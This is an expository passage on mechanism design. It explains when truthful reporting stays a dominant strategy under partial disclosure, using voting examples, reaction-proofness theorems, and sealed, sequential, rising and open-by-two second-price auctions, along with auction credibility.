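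If voter 1 reports L, voter 2 can bring about L or M. If she reports M, he can bring about only M, and if she reports R, he can bring about M or R. A plan for voter 2 picks one of the available outcomes for each report, and the picks are independent because he makes them at different information sets. So for any lie, some plan combines voter 1's worst outcome from truth with her best outcome from that lie. Truth is therefore dominant for voter 1 exactly when her worst outcome from truth is at least as good as her best outcome from any lie.

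| Voter 1's type | Possible winners after the truth | Worst of these for her | Best winner she could get by lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | L, M | M | M |
| M | M | M | M |
| R | M, R | M | M |

The rule passes for all three types, with a tie each time. Majority rule by roll call fails because, however an earlier voter votes, the later voters can still elect either candidate.

The test is the same when several people hear the first report, except that each list then contains every outcome they can bring about together. Nagel and Saitto apply it to the direct mechanism. If the organiser tells everyone whether a person has reported a certain type, truth can stay dominant only if a person of that type passes the test. They also prove that, in any mechanism, further disclosure eventually stops truth from being dominant, unless truth is obviously dominant once everybody sees every move, as it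 is in the vote on L, M and R.

Under another strategy-proof rule for the same voters, truthful reporting is not weakly dominant if voter 2 sees voter 1's report before making his own. Suppose the leftmost report wins, so that L is elected if anyone reports L, R only if both report R, and M otherwise. If voter 1's favourite is M and she reports it, voter 2 can elect L or M. If she reports R, he can elect any of the three. If he plans to elect L when she reports M, and M when she reports R, she gets her favourite only by falsely reporting R.

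Here the organiser can restore dominance by asking smaller questions:

1. Ask voter 1 whether she is of type L. If so, L wins and the vote ends.
2. Otherwise, ask voter 2 the same question. If he says yes, L wins.
3. If both say no, ask voter 1 to choose between M and R. If she says M, M wins.
4. If she says R, let voter 2 choose between M and R.

When voter 2 decides whether to elect L, he knows only that voter 1 has not claimed type L, so he cannot punish her for reporting M rather than R. If voter 1 is type M, she does best to say no in the first step, since saying yes elects L for certain. If the vote reaches the third step, she gets M by asking for it.

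### Reporting in steps

This procedure is a *gradual mechanism*. Wang and Zheng describe such mechanisms as the work of an administrator who sends people forms to fill in. Each form lists groups of types, and the person ticks the group that contains her own. A private message may come with the form and tell her something about what others have ticked. The administrator goes on until she knows enough to apply f. Formally, a gradual mechanism is an extensive game form with these properties:

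- Every action is a non-empty set of the mover's own possible types.
- The sets on offer at a move do not overlap, and together they make up the set the person chose last, or her whole domain if she has not yet moved.
- At the end of play, f gives the same outcome at every profile that fits the reports, and that is the outcome of the game.

In the leftmost vote, voter 1 begins by choosing between {L} and {M, R}. If she chooses {M, R}, she may later have to choose between {M} and {R}. If she chooses {L}, play can stop before voter 2 reports anything, because f selects L whatever his type. The one-shot game is the gradual mechanism in which everyone reports a single type at once.

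Truth-telling means choosing the set that contains one's true type. Exactly one such set is available as long as a voter has been truthful, but after a lie there may be none. Even then, her answers can't contradict each other, since a voter who has chosen {M, R} never sees L on a later form. Her answers therefore always match the honest answers of some type. To check dominance, it is enough to compare each type's honest answers with those of every other type, against all strategies of the other players.

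Bade and Gonczarowski proved an early revelation principle for procedures like these, showing that if any game implements a function in obviously dominant strategies, so does one in which people reveal their preferences step by step. Chew and Wang (*Generalizing Obvious Dominance using the Sure-thing Principle*, 2022) extend the idea to weaker forms of obvious dominance, which allow for some reasoning about separate cases. They apply these to generalized median voter schemes and find that an organiser can implement more functions when people can do more of this reasoning.

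### Splitting, coalescing and illuminating

The following tree, which Wang and Zheng call G¹, is a roundabout way of running the vote on L, M and R.

```
Voter 1 -- L or R --> Voter 2 -- L --> Voter 1 -- L --> L wins

-- R --> M wins
                              -- M --> Voter 1 -- L --> M wins

-- R --> M wins
                              -- R --> Voter 1 -- L --> M wins

-- R --> R wins
        -- M -------> Voter 2 -- L or R --> M wins
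                              -- M -------> M wins
```

Voter 1 first says whether she is of type M. Voter 2 hears this and answers. If voter 1 said "L or R", she must then say which, without having heard voter 2's answer. The three points at which she might do this, one for each answer voter 2 could give, therefore form one information set.

Three kinds of change turn this tree into the one-shot game. Coalescing merges two of a person's moves, and illuminating tells someone more. Both appeared earlier with the secret ballot. The third, *splitting*, asks someone for more detail after her last move, when nobody else will hear the answer. If voter 1 says M and voter 2 says "L or R", the organiser can add a last question asking voter 2 which he is. She can then coalesce his two questions, so that he chooses at once among L, M and R. She can also coalesce voter 1's two questions, because voter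 1 learns nothing between them. Finally, she undoes an illumination by no longer telling voter 2 whether voter 1 reported M.

| Stage | Voter 1's strategies | Voter 2's strategies |
|---|---|---|
| G¹ | 4 | 6 |
| Split voter 2's answer "L or R" | 4 | 12 |
| Coalesce voter 2's two answers (G²) | 4 | 9 |
| Coalesce voter 1's two answers (G³) | 3 | 9 |
| Stop telling voter 2 whether voter 1 said M (G⁴) | 3 | 3 |

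In G⁴ voter 2 moves second but knows nothing about voter 1's report. One more coalescing moves his choice to the start of the game, which gives the one-shot game.

Splitting raises voter 2's number of strategies from 6 to 12, but only by replacing each old strategy with two that always elect the same candidate. Coalescing removes a duplicate by merging voter 1's two strategies that began with M, which differed only in an answer she would never have to give, into one strategy in G³. Neither change gives a voter a new way to react to the other, so neither can affect whether truthful reporting is dominant.

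Going from G⁴ to G³ is different because voter 2 gains six plans that no earlier plan duplicates. For example, he can now report L if voter 1 said M and R if she did not. Illuminating is therefore the only one of the three changes that can destroy dominance. It gives voter 2 no new reason to lie, because once voter 1's report is fixed, he is at one information set or the other, and each answer leads to the same candidate as before. But truthful reporting may no longer be dominant for voter 1, since voter 2's report can now depend on hers.

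The method of comparing games by small changes to their trees is much older. Thompson's 1952 memorandum for RAND, *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, gave four simple transformations that can turn any game into any equivalent one. Two games are equivalent if they have the same table of strategies and results once duplicate strategies are removed. The first transformation is coalescing. The second adds a move that makes no difference, and splitting is a special case of it. The third interchanges two moves when the second mover does not see the first. The fourth, known as inflation and deflation, can produce games in which players forget what they once knew or did. Elmes and Reny later showed that the fourth is unnecessary if the rule for adding moves is modified. Illuminating is not on Thompson's list because it changes the table of strategies.

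Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019), in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, ask a stricter question, about the moves alone and not the outcomes attached to them. Two trees are equivalent in their sense if the same plans always lead to the same path of play. They prove that two trees are equivalent exactly when interchanging and coalescing moves are enough to turn one into the other. They also point out that players may not see an interchange as harmless, because only the person who moves first can fear being spied on. In the secret ballot, that person would fear an illumination that the organiser did not announce.

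### When it is safe to tell someone more

Suppose the organiser divides an information set of person i, the listener, into two. Let j be another person, the speaker. Take two preference profiles P and Q such that the others' reports lead i to the first new set in P and to the second in Q. Suppose also that everyone except i and j could give their answers in both profiles by following the same strategies, so that what i learns depends on j. The illumination is *incentive-preserving* if, for every such speaker and all such P and Q, j likes f(P) at least as much as f(Q) according to her preference in P. The same must hold with the two sets exchanged.

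The listener's own type may differ between P and Q because she can now answer differently at the two sets. The condition therefore applies the worst-against-best test to a single listener, holding everyone else's plan fixed.

The step from G⁴ to G³ passes. If voter 1 reports M, then M wins, and if she reports L or R, voter 2 can elect M or the candidate she named. If voter 1 is of type L or R, she gets M at worst by being honest and always gets M by claiming to be of type M. If she is of type M, she gets her favourite by being honest. The organiser could also let voter 2 distinguish L from R, which raises the number of his strategies from 9 to 27. The table for the open vote shows that this step passes too.

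Under the leftmost rule, truthful reporting remains weakly dominant if voter 2 is told whether voter 1 reported L, because a report of L decides the election. It is no longer weakly dominant if he is also told whether she reported M or R before he has ruled out L himself.

Whether an illumination is incentive-preserving also depends on what other people already know. In the majority vote between A and B, truthful reporting remains weakly dominant for voter 1 if one other voter hears her report, but not if both do. So if the organiser lets voters 2 and 3 hear it one after the other, the first illumination is incentive-preserving and the second is not, whichever voter hears it first.

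Wang and Zheng prove that truth is dominant in an illuminated game if and only if it was dominant before and the illumination is incentive-preserving. The proof depends on how illumination changes the strategies of the listener, i. Each of her new strategies combines two old ones, one for each new information set. If a change in j's report leaves i at the same set, i acts as she would have under one of her old strategies, so j still gains nothing by lying. If the change moves i from one set to the other, j gains nothing by lying if and only if the illumination is incentive-preserving.

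The paper's first theorem follows from this. *If f is strategy-proof, truth is dominant in a gradual mechanism if and only if some chain of steps connects the mechanism with the one-shot game and every illumination in that chain is incentive-preserving.* A chain connecting the two always exists. The organiser can split answers until every play of the game ends with a complete profile. After that, as long as someone has more than one information set, the organiser can either coalesce two of her moves or undo an illumination. Each of these two steps reduces the number of information sets, so the process ends, and it can end only at the one-shot game.

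Every chain leads to the same result. A chain from the one-shot game starts with truth dominant, and once an illumination destroys that dominance, no later step can restore it. An organiser can therefore also use the theorem to design a procedure, starting from sealed reports and disclosing a little at a time until any further disclosure would destroy dominance.

### Reaction-proofness

Building a chain is laborious when a game has many stages, so Wang and Zheng also give a condition that one can check in the game itself. It concerns any person i with two information sets that both come directly after the same earlier information set of hers and the same answer there. She has given the same answers on the way to both, so they differ only in what she has learned. The strategies of everyone except i and some other person j are held fixed, and j's behaviour can lead i to either set. The mechanism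 is *reaction-proof* if, in all such cases, each outcome that the fixed strategies still allow after j's honest answers is at least as good for j as each outcome they still allow after the answers that lead to the other set.

The second theorem in the paper is that *if f is strategy-proof, truth is dominant in a gradual mechanism if and only if the mechanism is reaction-proof.* To see that reaction-proofness is necessary, suppose it fails for i and j. Then i can plan to answer in the way that is better for j at the information set reached when j lies, and in the way that is worse for j at the one reached when j is truthful. Given this plan and the fixed strategies of the others, j gains by lying.

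For the other direction, suppose that j gains by lying against some strategies of the others. If a single list of the others' types fitted their reports both when j is honest and when j lies, f would not be strategy-proof. So at least one other person, i, must have given incompatible answers in the two cases. Her strategy is the same in both, so she must have been at different information sets. At the last information set that both cases share, she gave the same answer and then arrived at two different sets. Reaction-proofness applies to this situation, so if the mechanism is reaction-proof, j cannot have gained.

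Some games need no separate check that truthful reporting is dominant. For example, suppose the organiser asks voter 1 for her full type in the vote on L, M and R, and stops if she reports M. Otherwise the organiser asks voter 2 for his type without telling him whether she reported L or R. Voter 2 can infer from being asked that voter 1 did not report M, but he answers at only one information set, so he cannot make his answer depend on hers. Truthful reporting is dominant for both voters, and the organiser asks one question fewer whenever voter 1 reports M.

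*Strong reaction-proofness* is a stricter condition that is easier to verify. A mechanism satisfies it if, whenever i can react to j at two histories, at least one of those histories can lead only to outcomes that are equally good for j, whatever her type. Wang and Zheng's third theorem states that strong reaction-proofness implies reaction-proofness when f is strategy-proof.

The honest path and the dishonest path each have an earliest point after which j is indifferent among all the remaining outcomes. By strong reaction-proofness, nobody has had a chance to react to j before both points, so some list of the others' reports is consistent with both. By strategy-proofness, if the others report that list, the outcome of j's honest report is at least as good for j as the outcome of the dishonest one. Because of j's indifference after each point, the actual honest outcome is also at least as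 good for j as the actual dishonest one.

G³ is strongly reaction-proof because voter 2 can distinguish only a report of M from the other two, and a report of M decides the election. The version in which voter 2 hears voter 1's exact report is not strongly reaction-proof. Voter 2 can still choose between L and M after a report of L, and between M and R after a report of R, and voter 1 may care about both choices. Truthful reporting is still dominant in that version, so strong reaction-proofness is sufficient for truthful reporting to be dominant but not necessary. Many practical procedures are strongly reaction-proof, such as rising auctions and trading procedures in which people can react only to those who have already dropped out.

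### Four voters and five candidates

The example with four voters and candidates A to E, mentioned with the roll call, shows what checking reaction-proofness involves. Each voter who reports type A, the ranking from A to E, moves the winner one place towards A. Only voter 3 hears another voter's report, that of voter 1. Voter 3 therefore has four plans and the others have two each, so voter 1 faces 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations of the other voters' plans.

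Fix the reports of voters 2 and 4. The table gives the two candidates between whom voter 3 can then choose.

| Reports by voters 2 and 4 | If voter 1 reports A | If voter 1 reports E |
|---|---|---|
| Both report A | A or B | B or C |
| One reports A | B or C | C or D |
| Neither reports A | C or D | D or E |

In each row, the worst candidate a type A voter can get by being honest is also the best she can get by lying. This candidate is B in the first row, C in the second and D in the third. The same is true of a type E voter if the rows are read from right to left. The mechanism is reaction-proof, and truthful reporting is dominant for all four voters.

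Honesty is always at least as good as lying only when voter 1 compares them row by row, with the others' reports held fixed. If she is type A and considers all the cases together, honesty might elect any candidate from A to D, and a lie might elect any from B to E. Her worst honest outcome, D, is worse than her best dishonest one, B, so truth is weakly but not obviously dominant for her. The mechanism is not strongly reaction-proof either. To see that honesty is safe, she has to consider each combination of the others' reports separately, which Wang and Zheng regard as a real burden on participants.

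### Rules that need sealed reports

For some strategy-proof functions, any disclosure about others' types stops truthful reporting from being dominant. Wang and Zheng identify these functions by considering the smallest reaction a person could have, in which she chooses between only two of her types and learns only which of two groups the others' profile is in. If f allows even one such reaction while keeping honesty dominant for everyone else, an organiser can build a procedure around it. The person first reports either the pair of types or some other single type. If she reports the pair, then once the others have reported, she learns which group their profile is in and chooses one of the two types. If no such reaction keeps honesty dominant for everyone else, whatever the person, pair of types or division into two groups, truth cannot be dominant in any gradual mechanism in which someone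 learns about another's type before answering.

In the vote on L, M and R, each voter has three pairs of types, and the other voter's types can be divided into two groups in three ways. This gives nine minimal reactions for each voter. All eighteen are harmless because the vote is safe even when the second voter hears everything. Majority rule with three voters also allows some disclosure, since one voter may hear another.

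Ana and Ben each name a number for a project that costs 2, and each pays 2 minus the other's number. Suppose each of them values the project at 1 or 2. The project then always goes ahead, and neither person's number affects their own payment, so honesty is weakly dominant when the numbers are sealed. Now suppose Ben hears Ana's number before naming his.

| Ana's value | Ben's plan | Ana's gain if honest | Ana's gain if she lies |
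|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repeat her number | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2 | name the other number | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

If Ben hears Ana's report before making his own, he has a plan that rewards her for lying, whatever her type is. With only two possible types, any information about her report reveals it completely. The same is true when Ana hears from Ben first, so honesty is dominant here only if the reports are sealed. This also holds in the smallest second-price auction, with two bidders and two possible values.

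### What gradual mechanisms leave out

In the theorems, preferences only have to rank all the outcomes consistently. The numbers of people and outcomes must be finite, and the game must end after a bounded number of moves. A bidder who could name any sum of money would have infinitely many types, so a model of an auction has to use a grid of prices. Chance plays no part during the game, though the final outcome may be a lottery. An organiser who draws lots for the speaking order in advance can still use the theorems by checking the game for each possible order.

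Players must also have *perfect recall*, meaning that they never lose information they once had, including knowledge of their own actions. Battigalli and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the rules should describe what information players receive, while how well players remember it is a fact about the players themselves. Forgetting by other players does not undermine dominance, because a player who forgets can follow only some of the plans open to one who remembers, and so has fewer ways to react.

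The most substantial restriction is that people cannot contradict themselves. It rules out procedures that let a person answer honestly again after she has lied or made a mistake. The menu mechanisms of Mackenzie and Zhou, in which people repeatedly name their favourite item on a menu, can allow this, so their definition of dominance also covers what a person should do after her own mistakes. In a gradual mechanism, a type R voter who accidentally chooses {L} has no honest answer left.

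If the aim is only to implement f in dominant strategies, restricting attention to gradual mechanisms loses no generality. Given any extensive game that implements f this way, we can delete every history that cannot arise when people play their dominant strategies, and label each remaining action with the set of types that choose it. Wang and Zheng point out that the result is a gradual mechanism for the same f in which truthful reporting is dominant. People learn the same things along the way as in the original game, so the organiser keeps any benefit of letting them learn.

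Truth can be dominant in the pruned game without being dominant in the original. Suppose the organiser of the vote on L, M and R gives voter 2, who hears voter 1's report, a button that cancels the election, and both voters prefer any candidate to none. No type of voter 2 has a reason to press the button, so the construction deletes it and leaves the open vote, in which truth is dominant. But in the game with the button, voter 2 can plan to cancel if voter 1 reports L and to let M win if she reports M. A voter 1 of type L then does better by reporting M. An organiser who checks the pruned game therefore also needs to check that the real one has no extra moves, such as walking out, asking for a recount or appealing against the result.

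## Second-price auctions with sealed, open and rising bids

A seller wants a painting to go to the person who values it most, but only the bidders know their values. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This rule is a social choice function with money, and a person's type is the amount the painting is worth to her, here a whole number from 0 to 20. Someone with value 10 who wins at price 6 gains 4, and a loser gains 0. If several people tie for the highest bid, a lottery picks one of them to win and pay that bid. Each of them ranks the lottery by her average gain.

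The price follows the same principle as the payments in the election with money. Without the winner, the runner-up would have had the painting, so the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

### Sealed bids

Bidder 1 values the item at 10. Only the highest of the other bids matters to her, and the table gives her gain for five levels of that bid.

| Highest rival bid | She bids 7 | She bids 10 | She bids 13 |
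|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she bids 7, she loses the painting when she could have bought it for 9. If she bids 13, she wins it when the price is 12, which is more than it is worth to her. In every row, bidding her true value of 10 does at least as well as bidding 7 or 13.

Let v be a bidder's value, b her bid and r the highest rival bid. She gains v − r if b is above r, a share of v − r if b equals r, and 0 if b is below r, so her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she wins. If v is above r, the best she can get is v − r, and bidding v gets it. Underbidding changes her result only when b is at or below r, and then she loses all or part of this gain. If v is below r, winning would lose her money, and bidding v avoids it. Overbidding changes her result only when b is at or above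 r, and then she risks winning at a loss. If v equals r, she gains 0 whatever she bids. Truthful bidding is therefore weakly dominant, and the rule is strategy-proof.

If the winner paid her own bid rather than the second-highest bid, she would never gain anything by bidding truthfully. A bidder with value 10 facing a rival bid of 6 would gain 0 by bidding 10 and 3 by bidding 7.

### Bids announced in turn

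Now let bidder 1 announce her bid before bidder 2 bids. Bidder 2 has one information set for each of her 21 possible bids, so the number of his strategies increases from 21 to 21²¹, or about 6 × 10²⁷. Wang and Zheng open their paper with a strategy for bidder 2 that makes truthful bidding a mistake for bidder 1. Suppose her value is 10, and bidder 2 plans to bid 12 if she announces 10 and 0 if she announces anything else.

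| Bidder 1 bids | Bidder 2 replies | Result | Bidder 1's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | Bidder 2 wins and pays 10 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | Bidder 1 wins and pays 0 | 10 |

The proof for sealed bids held r fixed while b varied. Here r is 12 if she is honest and 0 if she lies.

Truthful bidding is still not dominant if the auctioneer tells bidder 2 only whether bidder 1's bid is odd or even. Bidder 2 can bid 20 after "even" and 0 after "odd", so if bidder 1's value is 10, she again gets the painting for nothing by bidding 9. The same construction works for any message that depends only on her bid. Bidder 2 bids 20 after the message that her honest bid produces and 0 after some other message. Bidding honestly then gains her nothing, while a bid that produces the other message wins the painting at price 0, or gives her an even chance of it if that bid is itself 0. Nagel and Saitto also note that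 truthful bidding is no longer dominant in this auction if anything about a bid is revealed.

No sensible bidder would follow the plan in the table. If bidder 2 replies 12 to a bid of 10, he wins the painting for 10 and loses money unless his value is at least 10. If he replies 0 to a bid of 9, he gives up a profit unless his value is at most 9. No value meets both conditions. In the roll call, voter 1 was safe if she could trust voter 3 not to act against voter 3's own interest. Bidder 1 is not safe even if she can trust bidder 2 not to act against his.

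Schummer and Velez describe a last bidder who bids her true value unless an earlier bid already exceeds it. In that case, bidding her true value would lose, so she bids zero. Suppose bidder 2 follows this plan and has value 8, and bidder 1 has value 7.

| Bidder 1 bids | Bidder 2 replies | Bidder 1's gain | Bidder 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 8 − 7 = 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 7 − 0 = 7 | 0 |

Once bidder 2 has heard the bid of 9, he is no worse off bidding 0 than 8, because he loses either way. But his losing bid sets the price. If he bid 8, bidder 1 would pay 8 for a painting worth 7 to her, and the risk of such a loss deters overbidding in a sealed auction. If he responds to a high bid by bidding 0, she avoids that risk and does best to bid high enough to make him do so. The painting then goes to the person who values it less, and the seller receives 0 instead of 7.

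Bidder 2's plan is also weakly dominant for him in the loose sense, since at each information set no other bid is better for him. Truthful bidding is therefore not optimal for bidder 1 even if she is certain that he will play a dominant strategy. Schummer and Velez trace the problem to the rule being bossy, because a loser's report can change what someone else pays without making the loser worse off. They also give an extreme equilibrium in which the first bidder bids more than anyone could value the object and everyone else bids zero.

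### Hiding the leading bid

Online auction houses such as eBay let people bid at different times and show them the losing bids so far, but hide the highest bid. Nagel and Saitto argue that this is the right amount to hide. Suppose the highest bid is 9 and the next is 5. A newcomer with value 8 sees only the 5. The leader might have bid 6, and then a bid of 8 would win at a price of 6, so the newcomer has a strict incentive to bid his value. His bid raises the price to 8. If the site showed him the 9, he could just as well bid nothing, and the leader would pay 5. A newcomer with value 4 knows that he cannot profit, but his honest bid would not affect the price anyway.

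This format is as-if dominant, in the sense introduced with the roll call, and Nagel and Saitto prove that it would not be if it revealed anything more. It does not make honesty weakly dominant. If everyone could bid only once, a bid would be revealed only after it had lost, when no reaction could matter to the bidder. On eBay, however, people can return and bid again. Suppose a rival plans to bid 5, then return with 20 if the 5 does not take the lead and stay away if it does. Bidder 1, with value 10, loses if she starts by bidding 10. If she starts with 4 and returns later with 10, she wins at a price of 5.

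### A price that rises

In a rising-price auction, the auctioneer starts at a low price and asks the remaining bidders at each price whether they stay or leave. Wang and Zheng study a version with whole-number values from 1 to m.

- If two or more bidders stay, the price rises by 1.
- If only one stays, she wins and pays the current price.
- If all the remaining bidders leave at the same price, a lottery picks one of them, who pays that price.
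- If the price reaches m, a lottery picks one of the remaining bidders, who pays m.

An honest bidder stays until the price reaches her value. Suppose m is 6 and three bidders have values 3, 5 and 4.

| Price | Bidder 1 (value 3) | Bidder 2 (value 5) | Bidder 3 (value 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays | stays | stays |
| 2 | stays | stays | stays |
| 3 | leaves | stays | stays |
| 4 | out | stays | leaves |

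Bidder 2 wins and pays 4, the second-highest value. The procedure is a gradual mechanism. At price 4, a remaining bidder has reported that her value is 4, 5 or 6, and now chooses between reporting {4} and {5, 6}. Bidder 2's final report is {5, 6}. The auctioneer never learns which of the two is her value and does not need to, since the result is the same for both. This gives the winner some privacy that a sealed bid would not.

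If bidders learn only that the auction is still going on, a strategy is a price at which to leave. Each bidder then has m strategies, as in the sealed auction, and they lead to the same results, so bidding honestly is dominant.

Truthful bidding remains weakly dominant if the auctioneer also announces who stayed and who left at every earlier price. At a price p below a bidder's value v, her rivals choose without knowing her choice at p, so their decisions at that price are the same whether she stays or leaves.

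- If at least one rival stays, she gains 0 by leaving. By staying she gains at least 0, since she can still leave when the price reaches v.
- If all her rivals leave, she gets only a share of v − p by leaving and all of it by staying.

When the price reaches v, leaving gives her a payoff of 0, and staying can only win her the painting at a price of v or more. Honesty is therefore best at every price. Rivals who later learn that she left cannot affect her payoff, because she is out of the auction.

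When bidders bid in turn, a bidder's low bid could persuade a rival to bid 0, and she would then win cheaply. In a rising auction, she cannot win by leaving while a rival remains. A spiteful rival who stays as long as she does can reduce her gain to 0, but she would also gain 0 by leaving before him.

The traditional auction, in which people in a room call out bids, does not have this property. Nagel and Saitto point out that bidders there can hear everything and can jump to a higher bid than necessary. Suppose bidder 1 has value 10, and a rival plans to call 12 if she opens with 1 but to stay silent if she opens with 5. She does better to open with 5 and win the painting at that price. Against a rival who never bids, she should open with 1, so she has no dominant strategy. The auction is still as-if dominant, because a bidder who assumes that rivals do not react should always make the smallest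 bid that can put her in the lead, as long as it is below her value.

### Decisions at the current price

In an auction room, bidders may also see one another's decisions at the current price. Wang and Zheng show with two small examples that this can destroy dominance but does not always do so.

In one example there are two bidders and two possible values, 1 and 2, so the only decision is whether to stay at price 1. Bidder 2 learns what bidder 1 has decided and plans to copy her. Suppose bidder 1's value is 2. If she stays, he stays, the price rises to 2, and a lottery picks the winner, who pays 2, so she gains 0. If she leaves, he leaves, and the lottery gives her an even chance of buying the item for 1. Her average gain is then 0.5, so she should leave.

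With more possible values, she can gain much more by leaving early. Suppose values run from 1 to 10, hers is 10, and bidder 2 copies her every decision. If she stays until the end, she gains 0. If she leaves at price 3, she has an even chance of gaining 7, for an average gain of 3.5.

The other example adds a third bidder but keeps the two values. Bidders 1 and 2 decide at the same time, and bidder 3 then learns only whether both have stayed. If bidder 2 leaves, bidder 3 learns "not both" whatever bidder 1 does, so he cannot react to her choice. If bidder 2 stays, what bidder 3 learns depends on bidder 1, but the table of her average gains shows that his reaction cannot make her regret honesty.

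| Bidder 1's value | She stays, bidder 3 stays | She stays, bidder 3 leaves | She leaves, whatever bidder 3 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1/3 | −1/2 | 0 |

If bidder 1's value is 2, she is indifferent among all the outcomes. If it is 1, leaving is honest and avoids a loss. The same is true of bidder 2, and nobody can react to bidder 3, so honesty is dominant for all three.

The disclosure would be harmful if bidder 3 learned bidder 1's decision itself. Suppose he copies her and bidder 2 leaves. If bidder 1's value is 2, she gains 0 by staying. If she leaves, all three enter a lottery for a gain of 1, so her expected gain is 1/3.

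A bidder who leaves can therefore benefit from a reaction only if everyone else might leave at the same price. The message "both stayed" reveals something about bidder 1, but it depends on her decision only when bidder 2 has stayed, and then leaving has already lost her the auction. Wang and Zheng conjecture from this that a rising-price auction keeps honesty dominant exactly when, at every price, no bidder can learn a rival's decision while she still thinks it possible that all her other rivals are leaving.

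### The open-by-two auction

Wang and Zheng turn this idea into a procedure they call the *open-by-two* auction. At each price, the remaining bidders decide one after another in a fixed order, and everyone knows all decisions at earlier prices. Once two bidders have stayed at the current price, all decisions at that price become public too. Until then, a bidder hears only that at most one person has stayed. One round with five bidders might go as follows.

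| Bidder | What the bidder hears about this price | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most one has stayed | stays |
| 2 | at most one has stayed | leaves |
| 3 | at most one has stayed | stays |
| 4 | 1 stayed, 2 left, 3 stayed | leaves |
| 5 | 1 stayed, 2 left, 3 stayed, 4 left | stays |

When bidder 4 hears about bidder 2's decision, two bidders have stayed, so the price must rise and bidder 2 must have lost.

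Wang and Zheng prove that truthful reporting is dominant by showing that the auction is strongly reaction-proof, meaning that others can react to a player's choice between two reports only when the reaction no longer matters to her under one of them. Suppose bidder i can react to whether bidder j stays or leaves. If i learns this from an earlier price, then j has already lost on the path where she left.

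If i learns it at the current price, then two people have stayed on at least one of the two paths, so someone other than j has stayed there. Let k be the first such person. When k decided, nobody except possibly j had stayed, so k heard "at most one has stayed". He would have heard the same if j had decided differently, so he stays on both paths. Since k stays, j has lost on the path where she leaves, and leaving gains her 0 whatever i does next. Staying gains her at least 0 if it is honest and at most 0 if it is not, so she has no reason to lie.

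Truthful bidding would no longer be dominant if this auction disclosed anything more. The only thing still hidden from a bidder i is whether nobody has stayed at the current price or exactly one person has, and who that person is. Any further hint must distinguish "nobody has stayed" from "only j has stayed" for some bidder j. Suppose the price is 4, j's value is 5, and i plans to stay if the hint is consistent with j having stayed and to leave otherwise. The other three bidders leave at 4. If j stays, so does i, and j cannot gain anything at price 5. If j leaves, all five leave, and she has a one-in-five chance of gaining 1, so she should leave even though her value is above the price.

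This limit depends on how the auction settles ties. In the ascending auctions in *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020), a bidder who quits can never win, and a fixed order of priority replaces the lottery. Quitting always gains 0, so nobody can profit from persuading others to quit at the same price. Akbarpour and Li leave open what bidders learn about one another, and honesty is dominant whatever they learn. However, tied bidders no longer have equal chances, and the price can differ slightly from the second-highest value because the winner pays the lowest value with which she would still have won. Suppose bidder 1 has priority. If her value is 5 and bidder 2's is 3, she wins and pays 3. If her value is 3 and bidder 2's is 5, bidder 2 must beat her outright and pays 4.

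### Why an auctioneer might want disclosure

A sealed second-price auction with no disclosure protects bidders from one another but not from the auctioneer. If the highest bid is $100 and the next is $60, the auctioneer can charge the winner $99 and claim that someone bid that much. The winner cannot tell, because an honest auction could have had the same result. Akbarpour and Li call such a departure from the rules *safe*, meaning that what each bidder sees has an innocent explanation.

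Akbarpour and Li report that a Connecticut auctioneer admitted charging an elderly mail bidder his full bid on every lot, even when the runner-up had bid considerably less. They also cite a newsletter's account of online advertising auctions in which the seller's side raises the minimum price after the bids have arrived. Vickrey had already noticed in 1961 that a seller could raise the winner's price after seeing the bids. An auction in which the winner pays her own bid avoids this problem, because she knows what she should pay.

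An auction is *credible* if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe departure from them. Akbarpour and Li consider auctions that maximise expected revenue when only the winner pays and bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution. No such auction can have all three of the following properties:

- Everyone bids once without hearing anything.
- Honesty is dominant.
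- The auction is credible.

Sealed auctions in which winners pay their own bids lack dominance, sealed second-price auctions lack credibility, and rising-price auctions require several rounds.

The rising-price auction is credible even if the auctioneer speaks to each bidder privately by telephone, because inventing a rival bid risks driving away the real bidder. Suppose values from 1 to 10 are equally likely, the painting is worth nothing to the seller, and the only remaining real bidder has accepted a price of 6. Her value is equally likely to be 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10. If the auctioneer pretends that someone has outbid her and asks for 7, she accepts with probability 4/5, so the expected revenue falls from 6 to 5.6.

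But if she has accepted only 2, asking for 3 raises the expected revenue from 2 to 3 × 8/9, or about 2.67. The auction is therefore credible only if it starts at the revenue-maximising minimum price, which is 5 or 6 in this example. An auctioneer who promises a lower minimum has a reason to invent bids until the price reaches the revenue-maximising level.

Disclosure can help bidders trust an auctioneer in these other cases. Nagel and Saitto show that the more a participant observes, the fewer courses of events are consistent with the rules, so violations are easier to detect. Akbarpour and Li likewise find that auctioneers have fewer ways to break the rules undetected if bidders can compare what they observed afterwards. In the example with the $99 price, the winner and the runner-up could expose the fraud together if there were no other bidders.

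In a rising-price auction, publishing the decisions made at earlier prices lets everyone check that two people stayed in each time the price rose, and honesty remains a dominant strategy. Publishing these decisions cannot expose an accomplice of the auctioneer who poses as a bidder and stays in to raise the price.

Wang and Zheng note that hiding bidders' decisions may also be costly in a physical auction house and may arouse suspicion. Many bidders nevertheless want secrecy. Akbarpour and Li describe bidders at major auction houses who signal by scratching an ear or lifting a pencil, and others who bid by telephone. The open-by-two auction would suit people who are willing to be seen bidding, but its auctioneer must still hide the first decisions at each price.

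*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that when only the seller knows their cost of parting with the object, no sealed auction that maximises the seller's profit is credible, even if winners pay their own bids. In the paper's example, two bidders each value the object at 1 or 2 with equal probability. To maximise profit, a seller with cost 0 should accept bids of 1 or 5/3, while a seller with cost 0.7 should accept only a bid of 2.

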